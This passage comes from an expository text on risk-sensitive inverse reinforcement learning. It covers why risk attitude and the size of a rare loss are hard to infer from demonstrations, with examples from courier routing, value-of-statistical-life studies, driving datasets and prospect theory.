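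The comparison also gives DistIRL information that the other methods lack. The demonstrators maximised CVaR, and DistIRL assumes CVaR at 5%. Wu and colleagues tested other assumptions on HalfCheetah. When they set CVaR to the worst 90% of outcomes, which is close to risk neutrality, the score fell to 2,851, about the same as behaviour cloning. With Wang's measure, another distortion risk measure, a strongly risk-seeking setting scored 445. So most of the advantage over simple copying depends on assuming roughly the right attitude to risk. These scores can't tell a modeller which attitude to assume in practice, since computing them requires the true reward. (For the standard setting, this test lists a score of 3,539.74 ± 44.26, which rounds to exactly the demonstrator's figure in the main comparison. One of the entries may be a copying error, but the gap between the risk measures is far larger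 than the discrepancy.)

Wu and colleagues also tested the method with one part removed at a time, using a version of HalfCheetah with skewed random rewards and a risk-averse demonstrator. They scaled the scores so that the best variant gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

| Reward model | What the critic predicts | Comparison with the demonstrator | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Quantiles | Dominance | 1.00 |
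| Random | Average | Dominance | 0.67 ± 0.31 |
| Random | Average | Means | 0.33 |
| Random | Quantiles | Means | 0.22 |
| Fixed | Average | Means | 0.22 |
| Fixed | Quantiles | Means | 0.00 |

The dominance loss makes the largest difference. The random reward adds 0.11 or 0.22 when the learner compares means, but no variant combines a fixed reward with the dominance loss. That combination might do well too, because returns vary even under a fixed reward when the environment and the policy are stochastic. The ablation therefore doesn't show whether imitating this demonstrator requires a random reward.

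In a lay summary, Wu and colleagues write that the method can detect rare outcomes that ordinary methods miss, but the penalties in their benchmarks are fairly frequent. A robot that exceeds the speed limit on 20 steps has an 88% chance of at least one penalty, whereas 20 trips over the courier's mountain road carry a 2% chance of a crash. The benchmarks support the claim for frequent, moderate losses. They don't test a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the calculation with 200 quantiles suggests that the method as configured would miss one.

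### Different spreads behind the same choices

Once the learner's policy matches the demonstrator's, both have the same returns under any reward distribution, so the dominance loss is always zero. The choice of reward distribution then depends on the prior and on the policy update, which has to lead back to the demonstrator's behaviour. The update ranks actions by CVaR, and many distributions have the same CVaR.

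The worst 5% of outcomes of a normally distributed reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ average μ − 2.06σ. If the agent in the gridworld ranks the goals by this average, all the rewards in the following table make the top goal equally attractive for a single visit.

| Mean | Standard deviation | CVaR at 5%, one visit | CVaR at 5%, total of two visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.06 | −0.92 |
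| 0.36 | 0.69 | −1.06 | −1.29 |
| 0 | 0.515 | −1.06 | −1.50 |
| −1.06 | 0 | −1.06 | −2.12 |

The first row is the true reward. A standard normal prior would select the second row, which is the closest to that prior among all the combinations of mean and standard deviation that give −1.06. Wu and colleagues restrict gridworld rewards to between 0 and 2, which excludes the certain loss in the last row, but that restriction is an assumption, as is the prior.

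The last column shows how behaviour could help distinguish the four rewards. If the agent has to visit a goal twice, the mean of the total reward is double that of one visit, but the standard deviation is only about 1.4 times as large. An agent that applies CVaR to the total would then value the four rewards differently, and its choices between two visits to the top goal and various fixed rewards would tell them apart. However, Wu and colleagues' convergence proof uses a *nested* version of CVaR, which applies the risk measure separately at each step. Under that version, two visits are worth −2.12 in every row (ignoring discounting), and we could replace each random reward with a fixed reward equal to its one-step CVaR without changing any choice. Behaviour would then reveal at most the CVaR of each reward, just as it reveals at most the mean in standard IRL.

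Wu and colleagues prove that, under conditions such as bounded rewards, training brings the reward model towards a point where small adjustments no longer improve the objective. That point may not be the true distribution, and they don't claim that the reward they recover is unique.

The meaning of the recovered spread is also unclear, because q is used in two ways. In the derivation, q approximates a posterior, which describes the learner's uncertainty about the reward. In training, the learner draws a new sample from q at every step, as if the reward itself were random. A risk-averse dispatcher would want to know which interpretation applies, because they imply different risks over many trips. Suppose q assigns a road a reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability. If the reward is fixed but unknown, 100 trips bring a total of either +1,000 or −1,000. If it varies independently from trip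 to trip, the total will usually be within 200 of zero.

The two roles of q also conflict where there are no data. For a road that no demonstration covers, q stays close to the prior, with a standard deviation of about 1. That is reasonable as a measure of the learner's ignorance, but as a description of the road it would mean that the reward varies randomly from trip to trip. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the method treats the reward distributions of different state-action pairs as independent. If ice makes two roads dangerous on the same mornings, the learner can't represent that correlation.

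### One crash, two explanations

The assumed attitude to risk matters even more for a rare disaster. Suppose a trip gains 10 minutes but carries a probability p of a single loss L. A courier who ranks roads by CVaR at 5% averages the worst 5% of trips. If p is at most 5%, all the crashes fall within this tail, where they make up a fraction p/0.05 of the trips. The crash therefore counts for

$$\frac{p}{0.05}\,L = 20\,pL = p\,(20L),$$

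which is exactly the expected loss for a risk-neutral courier who would lose 20L in a crash. If p is above 5%, the tail consists entirely of crashes. The first courier then counts the full loss L and no more, however common crashes become, while the second courier's expected loss keeps rising.

| Chance of a crash | Value of the road to a CVaR-5% courier who loses 12,000 in a crash | Value to a risk-neutral courier who loses 240,000 |
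|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −14 | −14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −230 | −230 |
| 1 in 100 | −2,390 | −2,390 |
| 1 in 20 | −11,990 | −11,990 |
| 1 in 10 | −11,990 | −23,990 |

The couriers act identically at every crash risk up to 1 in 20, and they err equally often if they make Boltzmann errors with the same beta. Their behavior would still match if barriers reduced the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, or if the risk were removed. DistIRL, which assumes CVaR at 5%, would at best infer a loss of 12,000 for both, and a learner that assumes risk neutrality would infer 240,000 for both. For a dispatcher who bears the same losses but cares about the average, a crash risk of 1 in 1,000 means an average loss of 12 minutes a trip if the loss from a crash is 12,000, and 240 minutes if it is 240,000.

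Crashes separate the two couriers only when the risk is above 5%. At a crash risk of 1 in 10, the CVaR courier would rather drive the road than accept a certain loss of 15,000 minutes, while the risk-neutral courier would rather accept the loss. It would be wrong to test this with real crashes, but everyday delays can also separate the couriers. Suppose a third road has no danger of a crash and, compared with the valley, saves 20 minutes on half of all trips and loses 10 on the other half. A risk-neutral courier values it at +5 and takes it. A CVaR-5% courier considers only the worst 5% of trips, values it at −10 and stays in the valley. If we assume that the courier has the same attitude towards delays as towards crashes, we can infer from this choice whether a crash is as bad as losing 12,000 minutes or 240,000. That assumption may well be false, since someone who tolerates the risk of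 a delay may still be terrified of crashing.

The same trade-off applies to a bell-shaped reward. A standard deviation of 1 deters a courier who considers only the worst 5% of cases as much as a standard deviation of 2.6 deters one who considers the worst half. A learner therefore can't determine from the courier's caution alone whether the road's reward varies a lot or the courier is very averse to variation.

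Some methods infer the risk attitude instead of fixing it. Singh and colleagues estimate a risk measure and a cost function together. Lazzati and Metelli take the reward as known and infer a utility function, which is easier to identify with demonstrations from several environments. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) describes the identifiability of coherent risk measures, a class that includes CVaR, as largely unresolved in IRL. It assumes a finite list of candidate attitudes that includes the true one. If the list contained both risk neutrality and CVaR at 5%, and the cost of a crash were unknown, choices about rare crashes alone still couldn't be used to distinguish the two.

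### Copying the spread of returns

A learner that only needs to behave like the demonstrator can avoid this problem. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) assume that the learner knows the reward and look for a policy with the same return distribution as the demonstrator's. They measure the mismatch by the *Wasserstein distance*, the whole area between the two quantile curves. In the example with four equally likely returns, this distance is (6 + 0 + 4 + 2)/4 = 3, because it also counts the cases in which the learner does worse. The learner doesn't have to assume a risk measure or work out why the demonstrator accepts some gambles and refuses others.

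If the distance is at most ε, the two average returns differ by at most ε and the two CVaRs by at most ε/α, which is 20ε at the 5% level. With a rare crash, the CVaR gap can reach this bound. A road that always gains 10 minutes is at a distance of 0.001 × 12,000 = 12 from the mountain road in case B, but the averages of their worst 5% of outcomes differ by 20 × 12 = 240. A learner that must reproduce a demonstrator's exposure to disaster therefore needs a much closer match than one that must reproduce the average.

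Lazzati and Metelli also show that such a learner needs memory. Suppose morning traffic makes a courier 10 minutes early or 10 minutes late with equal probability. In the afternoon, the courier drives fast if late, gaining 10 minutes, and slowly if early, losing 10, so the day's total is always 0. If the state records only that it is afternoon, a Markovian policy, which depends only on the state, can at best copy the proportions and drive fast half of the time. Its average is also 0, but a quarter of its days end 20 minutes ahead and a quarter end 20 minutes behind. Standard imitation methods match how often the courier takes each action in each state, which doesn't distinguish the two policies.

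They solve this by letting the policy depend on the reward accumulated so far, as well as on the state and the time step. They prove that some policy of this kind always matches the demonstrator's return distribution exactly. To limit the number of possible reward totals, they round each reward to a multiple of θ, which adds an error of at most θ times the number of steps.

One of their algorithms, RS-BC, counts how often the demonstrator took each action in each state at each level of accumulated reward, and copies those frequencies. The other, RS-KT, requires known transition probabilities. It estimates the demonstrator's return distribution directly from the total rewards in the demonstrations, then solves a linear program for the policy whose return distribution is closest to that estimate. The number of demonstrations RS-KT needs doesn't grow with the number of states or actions.

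In 50 small random environments whose demonstrators used memory, Lazzati and Metelli gave each method 10,000 demonstrations of five steps each. The average distance from the demonstrator's return distribution was 0.005 for RS-BC, 0.011 for RS-KT and 0.068 for ordinary behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning had barely improved after the first 300 demonstrations, but it did best when the demonstrators were Markovian. In environments with 300 states, RS-BC's distance was still 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations. RS-KT starts by estimating the return distribution, and its estimate was within 0.043 after only 300 demonstrations, which would put the final policy within about twice that distance. All of these environments were artificial, and even the largest was very small by the standards of robotics.

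All this relies on knowing the reward. If it is unknown, the learner can try to match the demonstrator's return distribution under every possible reward at once. Lazzati and Metelli prove that with known transition probabilities, the number of demonstrations needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but they have no practical algorithm for finding the policy. Even a perfect match would preserve choices that made sense only in the circumstances of the demonstrations. A learner that copied the returns of a courier who always took the valley would still save no time after the barriers went up, although the mountain road would now save 10 minutes a trip.

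## What a precaution reveals about a rare catastrophe

In most of the earlier examples, the courier sometimes takes the worse road by mistake, and the learner can infer how much worse it is from how often that happens. But someone who fears a disaster may never take the risky option, even by mistake. The learner then sees only refusals, which put a lower limit on how bad the disaster is but no upper limit.

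Suppose the mountain road saves 10 minutes and carries a probability p of a crash that costs L minutes. The road is worth 10 − pL to a risk-neutral courier, who refuses it only if

$$pL \ge 10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L \ge \frac{10}{p}.$$

If the chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000, a crash must lose the courier at least 10,000 minutes, or about a week, to explain the refusal. Losses of 12,000 minutes and ten million minutes both explain it. As before, only the product of the loss and the believed probability matters, so the minimum falls to 1,000 minutes if the courier believed the chance was 1 in 100, and people often misjudge small probabilities. The minimum also depends on the courier being risk neutral. A courier who ranks roads by the worst 5% of trips gives the same crash 20 times as much weight and would refuse at any loss above 500 minutes.

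### Why more refusals barely help

Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability that the courier refuses the road n times in a row is

$$P(n \text{ refusals} \mid L) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(pL-10)}}\right)^{n}.$$

The table gives this probability for different losses, with beta at 1 and a crash risk of 1 in 1,000.

| Cost of a crash, in minutes | Chance of one refusal | Chance of 1,000 refusals in a row |
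|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 50% | practically 0 |
| 15,000 | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 99.995% | 96% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 10,000,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

A thousand refusals are strong evidence for 20,000 minutes over 15,000, but they change the odds between 20,000 and ten million by less than 5%. The lower limit rises only with the logarithm of the number of refusals, n. The likelihood levels off at around 10,000 + 1,000 × ln n minutes, which is about 17,000 after a thousand mornings and 24,000 after a million. If the courier makes fewer errors than assumed here, the limit rises even more slowly.

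Above the limit, the posterior has the same shape as the prior. Suppose the learner uses a *Pareto* prior, a common model for quantities that are usually moderate and occasionally enormous. If we treat the refusal as a sharp cut-off at 10,000, the probability of a loss greater than x is

$$P(L > x) = \left(\frac{10{,}000}{x}\right)^{a} \quad \text{for } x \ge 10{,}000,$$

where a smaller tail index a makes extreme losses more likely. It doesn't matter whether the prior originally started at 100 minutes or 1,000, because cutting off the lower part of a Pareto distribution leaves another one with the same index. The mean is 10,000 × a/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

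| Tail index | Median loss | Mean loss | Road's value at a risk of 1 in 1,000 | Road's value at a risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15,900 | 30,000 | −20 | 9.7 |
| 1.1 | 18,800 | 110,000 | −100 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 20,000 | infinite | minus infinity | minus infinity |

The medians are close together, so three learners with these priors would roughly agree on the loss from a typical crash. The means differ because of losses too large for the courier's choices to distinguish. With an index of 1, the learner would refuse the mountain road even if barriers cut the risk to one in a billion. Capping the loss at, say, 40 years, or about 21 million minutes, gives a mean of about 77,000 minutes. A cap ten times higher gives nearly 100,000, and the refusals don't help the learner choose between the caps. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*,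 Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) point out a similar problem, in which terrain that a robot never meets in its demonstrations keeps whatever reward weight the designer started with.

### Putting a price on a small risk

The learner can estimate the loss from a crash much more precisely if the time saved by the mountain road varies. Suppose roadworks slow the valley road, so that the mountain road now saves 15 minutes, and the courier takes it. The loss from a crash is then equivalent to at most 15,000 minutes. The earlier refusal sets a lower limit of 10,000, and choices when the mountain road saves 11, 12 and 13 minutes would narrow the range further. The learner needs to see the courier take the mountain road at least once, because only that choice gives an upper limit.

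Economists use this method to put a figure on the risk of death. If someone will pay 100 dollars, but no more, to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the implied value is

$$\frac{\$100}{1/100{,}000} = \$10 \text{ million}.$$

This is the *value of a statistical life* (VSL). A hundred thousand such people would together pay 10 million dollars for a measure that prevents, on average, one death among them. The VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, and doesn't imply that anyone would accept certain death for 10 million dollars. In IRL terms, it is an inferred reward for a very bad state, measured in dollars.

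The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, sets the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year. At that value, a reduction of 1 in 100,000 in the risk of death is worth $142. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The department still uses the method it adopted in 2013 and has since adjusted the result for prices and real incomes, so the increase doesn't reflect new evidence about people's choices. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* provides some support for the income adjustment. It estimates that the VSL rises by about 1.1% for each 1% rise in income per head, with an interval of 0.67% to 1.55%.

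Most VSL estimates come from labour markets, according to reviews cited in Scotton's *New risk rates, interindustry differentials and the magnitude of VSL estimates*. Economists compare the wages of jobs with different death rates, adjust for other differences between the jobs and the workers, and calculate how much extra pay goes with each extra unit of risk. If lumberjacks earn an extra 1,000 dollars a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them each year, the VSL is 1 million dollars.

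*The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) quotes this example to reject it. Following the economist Peter Dorman, it argues that no evidence shows workers demand higher wages for more dangerous jobs. If Dorman is right, the wage method uses the wrong model of the demonstrator. Someone who takes a dangerous job because no other is available hasn't traded safety for money, so the choice doesn't reveal how much they value safety.

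Another criticism concerns the risk figures. Some early studies counted all deaths among people in an occupation, whether or not their work had caused them, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Using data from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*. Official rates also relied on voluntary reports from a limited sample of firms, and an industry average hides the difference in risk between a roofer and an accountant at the same company. These errors matter because the VSL is extra pay divided by extra risk. If the true difference in risk between two jobs is twice the recorded one, the true VSL is half the estimate. The newer census counts all job-related deaths and checks them against several sources. *Randomized Safety Inspections and Risk Exposure on the Job* (Lee and Taylor, 2017) still describes the wage models as plagued by measurement problems. It instead uses randomised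 safety inspections, which can change how dangerous a job is for reasons unrelated to who chose it.

The published estimates may also be a biased selection. If researchers rarely report a VSL that is negative or statistically insignificant, the published average is too high. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, find that correcting for this cuts the average wage-based VSL by 70–80%, which would reduce $10 million to $2–3 million. Surveys that ask people directly what they would pay have the same problem, and *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates* attributes about 90% of their mean published value to this bias. Viscusi finds that the bias is much greater in collections of each study's "best" estimate than in collections of all the estimates.

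In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped calculating the dollar value of lives saved when it sets rules for fine particles and ozone. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the agency called its past valuations too uncertain. But if the agency bases its decision on the remaining dollar figures, leaving out an uncertain value has the same effect as setting it to zero.

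### Four ways to cross an estuary

Travel choices can provide more direct evidence than wages. León and Miguel (2016), in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, studied people travelling between Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, and its international airport, which lies across an estuary about 16 kilometres wide. There is no bridge, and the journey by land takes more than six hours. Travellers could choose from up to four crossings over the study period.

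| Crossing | Fare, in dollars | Journey, in minutes | Deaths per 100,000 passenger trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry, with bus | 2 | 100 | 4.43 |
| Water taxi | 40 | 45 | 2.55 |
| Hovercraft | 35–60 | 40 | 3.88 |
| Helicopter | highest of the four | 12 | 18.41 |

Suppose a traveller values an hour at 30 dollars and cares only about money, time and the risk of death. The water taxi costs 38 dollars more than the ferry but saves 55 minutes, worth 27.50 dollars, so a traveller who takes it pays a net 10.50 dollars to reduce the risk of death by 1.88 in 100,000. Taking the water taxi therefore implies a VSL of at least about 560,000 dollars, and taking the ferry implies a VSL of at most that. For someone who values an hour at more than about 41 dollars, the time saved is worth the extra fare by itself, so choosing the water taxi reveals nothing about how much they value safety.

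León and Miguel combined data on 1,793 trips by 561 travellers. Their logit model has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, with one coefficient for the chance of surviving the trip and another for its total cost in money and time. The VSL is the first coefficient divided by the second, with the sign reversed. Multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies both coefficients by that constant, so the unknown reward scale, which is a problem elsewhere in IRL, cancels out. The average VSL was $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the others, with wide confidence intervals.

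These figures depend on what else the model includes. When León and Miguel left out travellers' ratings of comfort, noise, crowding and similar features, the estimate for Africans fell to 295,000. The model also lets VSL vary between travellers, so the figures depend on the distribution assumed for the underlying coefficients. León and Miguel chose a triangular distribution because it has no thick tails of extreme values. Normal and lognormal distributions gave largely uninformative confidence intervals.

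The model also assumes that travellers know the historical death rates. When León and Miguel asked travellers to rank the crossings by safety, 63% correctly named the helicopter as the most dangerous. But 60% thought the ferry was the safest, although its record was the second worst, and only 7% named the water taxi. A passenger who believes the ferry is safest hasn't knowingly accepted more danger to save 38 dollars. León and Miguel found similar values for Sierra Leoneans and other Africans, and little change when they excluded first-time visitors. This suggests that differences in local knowledge don't explain the results, but it can't rule out a mistake that all the groups share.

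### Estimating the odds from outcomes

Even the official odds may be uncertain, because the water taxi had only one recorded accident when León and Miguel calculated its death rate. With one accident observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. If the water taxi's true death rate were just 75% higher than the recorded one, the ferry would be safer than the more expensive water taxi.

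The courier's learner has the same difficulty. Suppose other drivers have made 300 trips over the mountain without a crash. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per trip, the chance of this is

$$0.999^{300} \approx 0.74,$$

so a clean record is what we should expect whether the road is slightly dangerous or perfectly safe. To find the highest risk that the record leaves plausible, we can look for the p at which 300 clean trips would happen only 5% of the time. This is about 3/300, or 1%. The same rule, three divided by the number of clean trips, shows that the learner needs about 3,000 of them before it can put the risk below 1 in 1,000. Estimating a risk of that size with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, and therefore about 100,000 trips.

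A learner that treats 300 clean trips as proof of safety will conclude that a courier who still refuses the road is irrational or dislikes mountains. Suppose instead it assumes that the courier is risk-neutral and knows the true odds. The smallest loss that would justify the refusal is then 10/p, which is 1,000 minutes if p is 1% and grows without limit as p approaches zero. If the learner began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after 300 clean trips the probability that p is below some small number ε is about 301ε. It follows that

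$$P\left(\frac{10}{p} > x\right) \approx \frac{3{,}010}{x} \quad \text{for large } x,$$

which is a Pareto tail with an index of 1, so this smallest loss has an infinite mean. The learner never assumed a heavy-tailed loss. The tail arises because 300 trips can't rule out a minute risk, and only an immense loss would make a minute risk worth avoiding. Independent evidence about the loss removes the problem. If the learner knows that a crash costs 12,000 minutes, for example, the refusal shows that the courier thinks the risk is at least 1 in 1,200.

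### Missing crashes

The calculation with 300 trips assumes that the record shows the danger without precautions. Suppose everyone who uses the mountain road slows down at a blind bend, which adds 2 minutes to the trip and cuts the risk of a crash there from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. In 10,000 careful trips, there is a 90% chance of no crash, and a more effective precaution would leave even less evidence of the danger.

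A risk-neutral driver who gives up 2 minutes to cut the risk of a crash from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 must think a crash is at least as bad as losing about 2,000 minutes. But if the learner mistakes the recorded risk, 1 in 100,000, for the risk without slowing down, it will assume that slowing down can remove no more than that, and infer that a crash is at least as bad as losing 200,000 minutes. If it takes the risk to be zero, no finite loss can explain the behaviour, and it may infer that the drivers enjoy going slowly. If it then takes the bend at full speed, it will face the risk of 1 in 1,000. To estimate that risk beforehand, it would need evidence from outside the record, such as crashes at similar bends where people don't slow down, or a physical model of the van.

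Crashes may also be missing from the data because couriers who crash stop giving demonstrations. Suppose 1,000 couriers each plan to drive the mountain road 1,000 times, at a risk of 1 in 1,000 per trip, and anyone who crashes quits the job. About 368 of them finish. If a researcher collects demonstrations only from couriers who are still working, the data contain 368,000 trips and no crashes, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of about 1 in 120,000. More data from these couriers would make the learner more confident in this false conclusion. A courier who refuses the road when it would save 10 minutes would then seem to think that a crash is as bad as losing at least 1.2 million minutes, which is 120 times the correct lower bound.

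The remedy is to collect data on outcomes separately from data on choices. León and Miguel interviewed living travellers, but took their accident figures from the records of a United Nations engineering office in Freetown and checked them against newspapers.

### Rare failures in driving data

Driving datasets have the same gap. *RCG* (2025), a study of crash scenarios, reports that they overwhelmingly record normal behaviour and that truly critical events are sparse or missing. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites safety-critical interactions as making up less than 0.03% of driving time, or under 18 minutes in 1,000 hours.

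Seyam and colleagues tested two driving systems, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, in simulated encounters with stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, so the main problem was choosing what to do. To train the systems for such encounters, the researchers searched for movements by another car that would make each system crash, then used geometry to calculate an escape route. They rejected the 15% of cases in which no route could clear the other car by 4 metres after a one-second delay. They turned 50 scenes per system into realistic video and trained the systems on these together with ordinary driving. The share of encounters ending in a collision fell from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive and from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive.

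DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points when it trained on scenes designed for it, but by only 6.7 points when it trained on scenes designed for SparseDrive. The test makes encounters dangerous on purpose, so these rates don't estimate how often the systems would crash on ordinary roads. The escape routes came from a formula that maximises the distance to the other car, so they can teach a system to avoid a collision, but not how much time or comfort a human driver would give up to avoid one.

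A system could also reduce collisions by driving more timidly. *OnCue* (2026), which compares a planner trained on ordinary logs with one also trained on avoidance demonstrations, partly separates this effect from better avoidance. In 484 tests, adding the demonstrations lowered the collision rate by 54.8 percentage points and raised the share of safe responses from 6.5% to 37.8%, but the planner also made less progress. In the roughly 115 tests where the planner trained on demonstrations travelled at least as far as the other when there was no hazard, its collision rate was still 35.1 points lower.

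Adding records of real crashes isn't a simple alternative. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) note that a crash record usually doesn't contain the manoeuvre that would have prevented the crash, so there is nothing suitable to imitate. They had no access to real collision data and generated 1,902 synthetic crash scenarios. Their system learned from a simulator's scores for safety, efficiency and comfort instead of copying the driver. Its planning in collision-prone scenarios was 56% better than that of earlier systems, but the scoring rule replaces the reward that IRL would try to infer.

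A learner also has to know which demonstrations failed. In the robot experiments of *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), treating collisions separately from successes reduced the collision rate in the hardest environment by 5.34% compared with imitating successes alone. Mixing the two kinds of data directly gave the worst results. An IRL method that treats every recorded action as a good choice would make a similar mistake by inferring that a driver who skidded into a wall wanted to hit it. Skilled demonstrations of emergencies are also hard to obtain. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes collecting optimal demonstrations for a skidding car as nearly impossible, because human drivers struggle to react appropriately.

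Simulators let researchers observe people near a disaster without harming them. Singh and colleagues asked ten people to follow an erratic car in a driving game as closely as possible without hitting it. A minute of training data from each participant was enough to distinguish very cautious drivers from roughly risk-neutral ones. The risk-sensitive model predicted their behaviour better than a risk-neutral model, especially when a collision was a serious possibility. Each participant kept choosing between closeness and safety, so the data included risks they accepted as well as risks they refused. But a crash in a game has little consequence for the player, so the risks people accept there may not show how much they would give up to avoid a real one.

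## How human misjudgment of rare events distorts the inferred reward

A courier's choices show how much the possibility of a crash counts against the mountain road. The learner divides this amount by the probability of a crash to infer the loss the courier assigns to one. If the courier overweights or underweights that probability, the inferred loss is too large or too small by the same factor.

### Risks that people read about

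*Prospect theory*, a model of choice from psychology, multiplies the value of each outcome by a *decision weight* instead of its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these weights from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Each student chose between gambles with stated odds and various certain amounts. For losses with a probability of 10% or less, 80% of the choices were risk-averse.

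The weighting curve they fitted to losses is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\big(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\big)^{1/\delta}},$$

with a median δ of 0.69. If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. A lower δ raises the weight of small probabilities and reduces the weight of large ones. For a crash with a probability of 0.001, the numerator is about 0.0085 and the denominator about 1.011, so the weight is about 0.0084.

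Suppose a crash costs the courier 12,000 minutes, and the courier weights a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash as 0.0084. The courier then takes the mountain road only if it saves at least 0.0084 × 12,000, or about 101 minutes. A learner that assumes undistorted probabilities divides 101 by 0.001 and infers a loss of 101,000 minutes, which is 8.4 times too large. If barriers then cut the risk to 1 in 10,000 and the road saves 10 minutes, taking it is worth 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 minutes a trip, but the learner values it at 10 − 10.1 = −0.1 minutes and takes the valley road.

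Overweighting differs from a false belief. The courier may know that the chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000 and still act as if it were 8.4 in 1,000. Manski's remedy of asking people for their probabilities therefore doesn't correct for overweighting. Whether overweighting is an error depends on what the courier would endorse on reflection, which we can't determine from actions alone.

The size of the distortion depends on the odds.

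| Chance of a crash | Decision weight | Inferred loss, as a multiple of the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0084 | 8.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 17 |

Each tenfold reduction in the risk roughly doubles the multiple. A learner that observes the courier before and after the barriers go up will therefore infer a loss of 101,000 minutes from the first set of choices and 208,000 from the second. This contradiction shows that the learner's model of the courier is wrong. If the courier instead ranks roads by the worst 5% of trips, the multiple is 20 at both risks, so the two estimates agree and the error goes undetected.

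The calculation so far leaves out two other parts of prospect theory. In Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, losses count 2.25 times as much as equal gains, and people become less sensitive to each extra unit as gains and losses grow. Here, the first effect raises the time the courier would demand, and the second lowers it. With both included, the courier would demand about 134 minutes, and the inferred loss would be 11 times too large.

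All these figures for a 1 in 1,000 risk are extrapolations, because Tversky and Kahneman tested no probability below 1% and claim a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 like a certain loss of $3, which is 1.5 times the average loss of $2, and a 1% chance of losing $400 like a certain loss of $14, which is 3.5 times the average loss of $4. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether.

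### Risks that people experience

Most couriers learn about a road by driving it. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared learning from experience with reading the odds in an experiment with 100 students in Haifa. In one problem, the students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Half of them read these odds. The others saw two buttons, and each click showed one randomly drawn result. They could click as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted for money.

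Of the students who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. Across six such problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and in every problem the samplers chose as if the rare result mattered less.

One reason is that the students drew small samples, with a median of 15 clicks per problem divided between the two buttons. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss of 32. All 12 students who saw that loss less often than its probability predicts then chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws, which are unlikely to include a rare event, also mattered more than early ones. The second half of a student's sample correctly predicted 75% of the final choices, against 59% for the first half.

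*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 data sets in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices from experience. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was safe, as the valley road is, and much smaller when both were risky. The original experiment therefore seems to have found an unusually large effect. With one safe option, the gap also grew as the rare event became rarer.

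Researchers disagree about how much of this gap comes from small samples. Fox and Hadar suggested that sampling error explains it, according to Barron and Ursino (2013), who argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people underweight rare events even beyond that. Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause, and that in 36% of the trials people never saw at least one of the possible results. But a gap remained when the samples closely matched the true odds.

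Sampling error alone can seriously mislead a learner. Suppose many couriers have each driven the mountain road 100 times and estimate its risk from their own trips. About 90% of them have never crashed and treat the road as safe. Another 9% have crashed once and put the risk at 1 in 100. If the learner assumes that they all know the true risk of 1 in 1,000, it draws these conclusions about a crash that really costs each of them 12,000 minutes:

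| Courier | Chance the courier acts on | Minutes the road must save | Loss the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has read the odds and overweights them | 0.0084 | 101 | 101,000 |
| Uses the true odds | 0.001 | 12 | 12,000 |
| 100 trips, no crash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 trips, one crash | 0.01 | 120 | 120,000 |

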